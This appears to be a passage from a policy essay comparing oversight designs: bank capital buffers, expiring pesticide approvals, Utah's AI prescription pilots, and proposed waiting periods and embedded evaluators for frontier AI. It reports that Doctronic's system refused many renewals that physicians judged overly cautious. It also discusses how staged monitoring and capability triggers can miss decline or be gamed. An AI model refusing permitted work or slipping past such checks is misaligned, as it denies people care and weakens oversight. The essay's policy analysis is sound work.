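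National authorities may depart from the guide, and have set buffers both below and above the rate it implied. China's gap reached about 30 points in early 2016, three times the level for a full buffer, but China set the rate at zero when it formally established its buffer in 2020. Britain's gap was far below zero when the Bank of England set rates of 1% in 2018 and 2% in 2023. No systemic banking crisis followed in China, though many property developers defaulted from 2021, so it isn't obvious whether following the guide would have been better.

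The authorities have a binding duty to decide. In the EU, they must set a rate every quarter and publish it with the gap, the guide figure and their reasons. They can choose zero every time, but they must explain each decision.

When the pandemic struck in March 2020, many countries had no buffer to release. Several have since adopted a standing buffer of 1% or 2% in normal times, which they can cut in an emergency, so their regulators don't have to recognise a boom in time to build one. Benefits offices could likewise be required to keep trained caseworkers in reserve from the first day, whatever the indicators show.

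### Approvals that expire

An expiring permission shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the holder. It ends unless the holder passes a new assessment, so the regulator doesn't need to show that something has gone wrong.

The EU has long experience of this with pesticides. In the 1990s it began to reassess about 1,000 active substances already on the market. By the end of the review in 2009, about 250 had passed and about 70 had failed. Most of the others left the market because companies withdrew them or never submitted a complete file. Some of those may have been dangerous and others may have been harmless but not earned enough to justify the paperwork, and the review didn't show which were which.

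New EU approvals of pesticide ingredients normally last ten years, but the law extends an approval if the reassessment is late through no fault of the applicant. The approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the assessors hadn't finished, so the European Commission extended it by a year and then renewed it for ten. An expiry date works only if the regulator has enough staff to do the new assessment in time.

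### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's pilots for AI prescriptions also have end dates. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test AI. By early October 2026, two of these pilots had started, and a third, for refills, had not. Nolla Health's system issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. It chooses from pre-approved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. That pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs under a 12-month agreement described in National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026).

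Both companies start with full review by physicians and reduce it in stages.

| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each one (100 patients) | A physician approves each one |
| 2 | Physicians review daily, after the AI has issued them (500 patients) | A clinician reviews soon after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Clinicians review a random sample |

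The Doctronic column is based on the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check.

Small weekly samples can miss a slow decline. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so suppose that physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and at first disagree with 4% of them. If they raise an alarm whenever they disagree with three or more in a week, they will get a false alarm about once in 23 weeks while the rate stays at 4%. If the rate then doubles to 8%, the chance of an alarm in any given week is only 21%.

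Adding up the disagreements across weeks makes the decline easier to detect. If the rate climbs evenly from 4% to 8% over a year, the running count reaches three standard deviations above the expected number in about week 49. But the one-year pilot also includes two earlier stages. If they take three months, the pilot will end with the count only about two standard deviations above the expected number. A larger sample would find the decline sooner, and acne cream is a fairly safe product to learn this on.

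The baseline is uncertain too. If physicians disagree with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The baseline also depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, while either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. If the state used the first method at the start and the second a year later, a fall from 97% to 94% would look like a rise from 91% to 94%.

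Nolla's weekly sample includes only prescriptions the AI issued, so it leaves out people the AI turned away. In Doctronic's pilot, the system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The company also hopes to add more drugs, including some injections. Each change may be sensible, but the results from stage one would then describe a different system from the one in use.

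The Utah Department of Commerce can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, and the company must report every month. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension. The department refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, which was a reasonable ground. The board is only advisory, so the department didn't have to comply. However, the state has not rushed to loosen review, and Doctronic was still in stage one seven months after the partnership began.

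In an early status report on its Doctronic page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefit. That is a good reason to continue a test, but not to make it permanent. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla allows for extensions, and the parties can amend the plan in writing. An extension would be a fresh assessment if physicians again approved 100 new cases one by one and compared the results with those from the first month. If the state reads only the latest weekly samples, the extension will be another small change judged against a moving baseline.

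### Waiting periods for frontier AI

Proposals for the most capable AI models now include binding rules on the pace of development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. The law would let the government block risky training. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

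Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to find faults before the model passes them on to its successor. As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could get longer. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

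Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models lie ahead once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The longer waits Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months, a serious delay if evaluators can use the time.

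A waiting period still limits only the speed of each step. Once it ends, the company may continue whatever anyone has found, unless the government uses its power to stop it. The trigger also needs careful definition. If only a "much stronger" model triggers the wait, and the company compares each model with the previous one, it could train five slightly stronger models in a row and never wait. Anthropic's promise is better on this point because a small advance at the frontier also counts. A legislator could combine the two by requiring a wait whenever capabilities have risen by a set amount since the last wait, however many models the company trained in between.

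### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. An evaluator who stays for years can see things a visitor cannot, such as staff gradually relying more on AI for decisions they used to make themselves.

Nuclear regulation shows that inspectors stationed on site can still fail to act on gradual damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate into the lid of the reactor for years. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water at that spot. The commission's review found that inspectors had known of warning signs,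 including deposits of boric acid on the lid, and hadn't followed them up. Evaluators in AI companies would likewise need a list of indicators with starting values, and someone outside the company who has to respond when an indicator crosses a limit.

Confidentiality makes that response harder. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its public report on Anthropic. The capital buffer suggests a partial answer, because authorities publish the credit gap for a whole country without revealing any bank's loans. A regulator could similarly collect secret figures from each AI company and publish only the total. With few companies, though, the total reveals a lot about each one. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

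Someone would at least have to calculate such a total, and no regulator currently does. Suppose five companies each train three frontier models a year and wait 60 days after each. All five follow the rule, but together they still produce 15 models a year, or about one every three and a half weeks. Banking rules address a related cross-border problem. If a country raises its buffer, foreign supervisors generally apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending there. AI has no equivalent arrangement, and nobody has agreed on what the total should include.

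### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. The suspicion here is that a leading company wants rules that would hold back its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged facing this accusation over earlier calls for regulation. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" about the November plan. Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself.

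The criticism is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they favour the large one. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the world's frontier would make the leader wait while its rivals caught up, but one that applied to every company's best model would help preserve the leader's advantage. Anthropic's own steps don't seem to have worried investors, since Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

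The rules may still be good, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. DePuy's rivals, for example, would have gained from a stricter review of its hip implant. The sensible precaution is to give the company no say in who the evaluators are, what counts as a stronger model, what the evaluators may publish, or who can end a wait early.

### A limit for the benefits office

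For the benefits office, a running limit is probably the best of these designs. A credit-style indicator would leave the decision to the director, and an expiry date might arrive after the last skilled caseworker had left.

A limit on the unreviewed share alone would be easy to game, so the office should count poor reviews as well. If caseworkers miss 15% of planted errors, the office treats 15% of reviewed decisions as unchecked and adds them to the unreviewed ones. The invented figures from the earlier four-quarter example give the following result.

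| | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without review | 10.0% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 20.8% |
| Planted errors missed | 15.0% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Decisions effectively unchecked | 23.5% | 32.3% | 40.8% | 52.9% | 60.4% |

Suppose the ministry that funds the office sets the limit at 35%. The office exceeds it in the second quarter. If nothing had changed since the start, a figure based on 40 planted errors a quarter would exceed the limit by chance only about once in 20 years.

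The director of the office must then act within ten working days. The system gets no new authority, and the office returns to the settings it had on the first day. These steps alone would lower the figure only to 37%, because caseworkers would still miss 30% of errors, so the director must also improve the reviews, for example by asking caseworkers to decide each claim before they see the system's answer. The freeze ends when a new set of planted errors puts the figure below 35%. If the director does nothing, the supplier restores the old settings. Only the ministry can raise the limit, and only after comparing the whole office with its first year.

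The rule, like the control chart's alarm, would come too late to prevent the shortage of trained staff, so the office would also need a standing reserve. It needs 20 trained people and loses about eight a year, so it should have 28 before giving the system more authority. It started with 26, so the ministry should have refused the first change until two more had qualified.

Reversing the trend is still practical in the second quarter. The office makes 100,000 decisions a year, so cutting the unreviewed share from 15.4% to 10% would take about 450 more reviews a month, or 15 for each of its 30 caseworkers. If the office waited until the share reached 46%, it would need 3,000 more reviews a month, and few of its staff would still know how to do them well.
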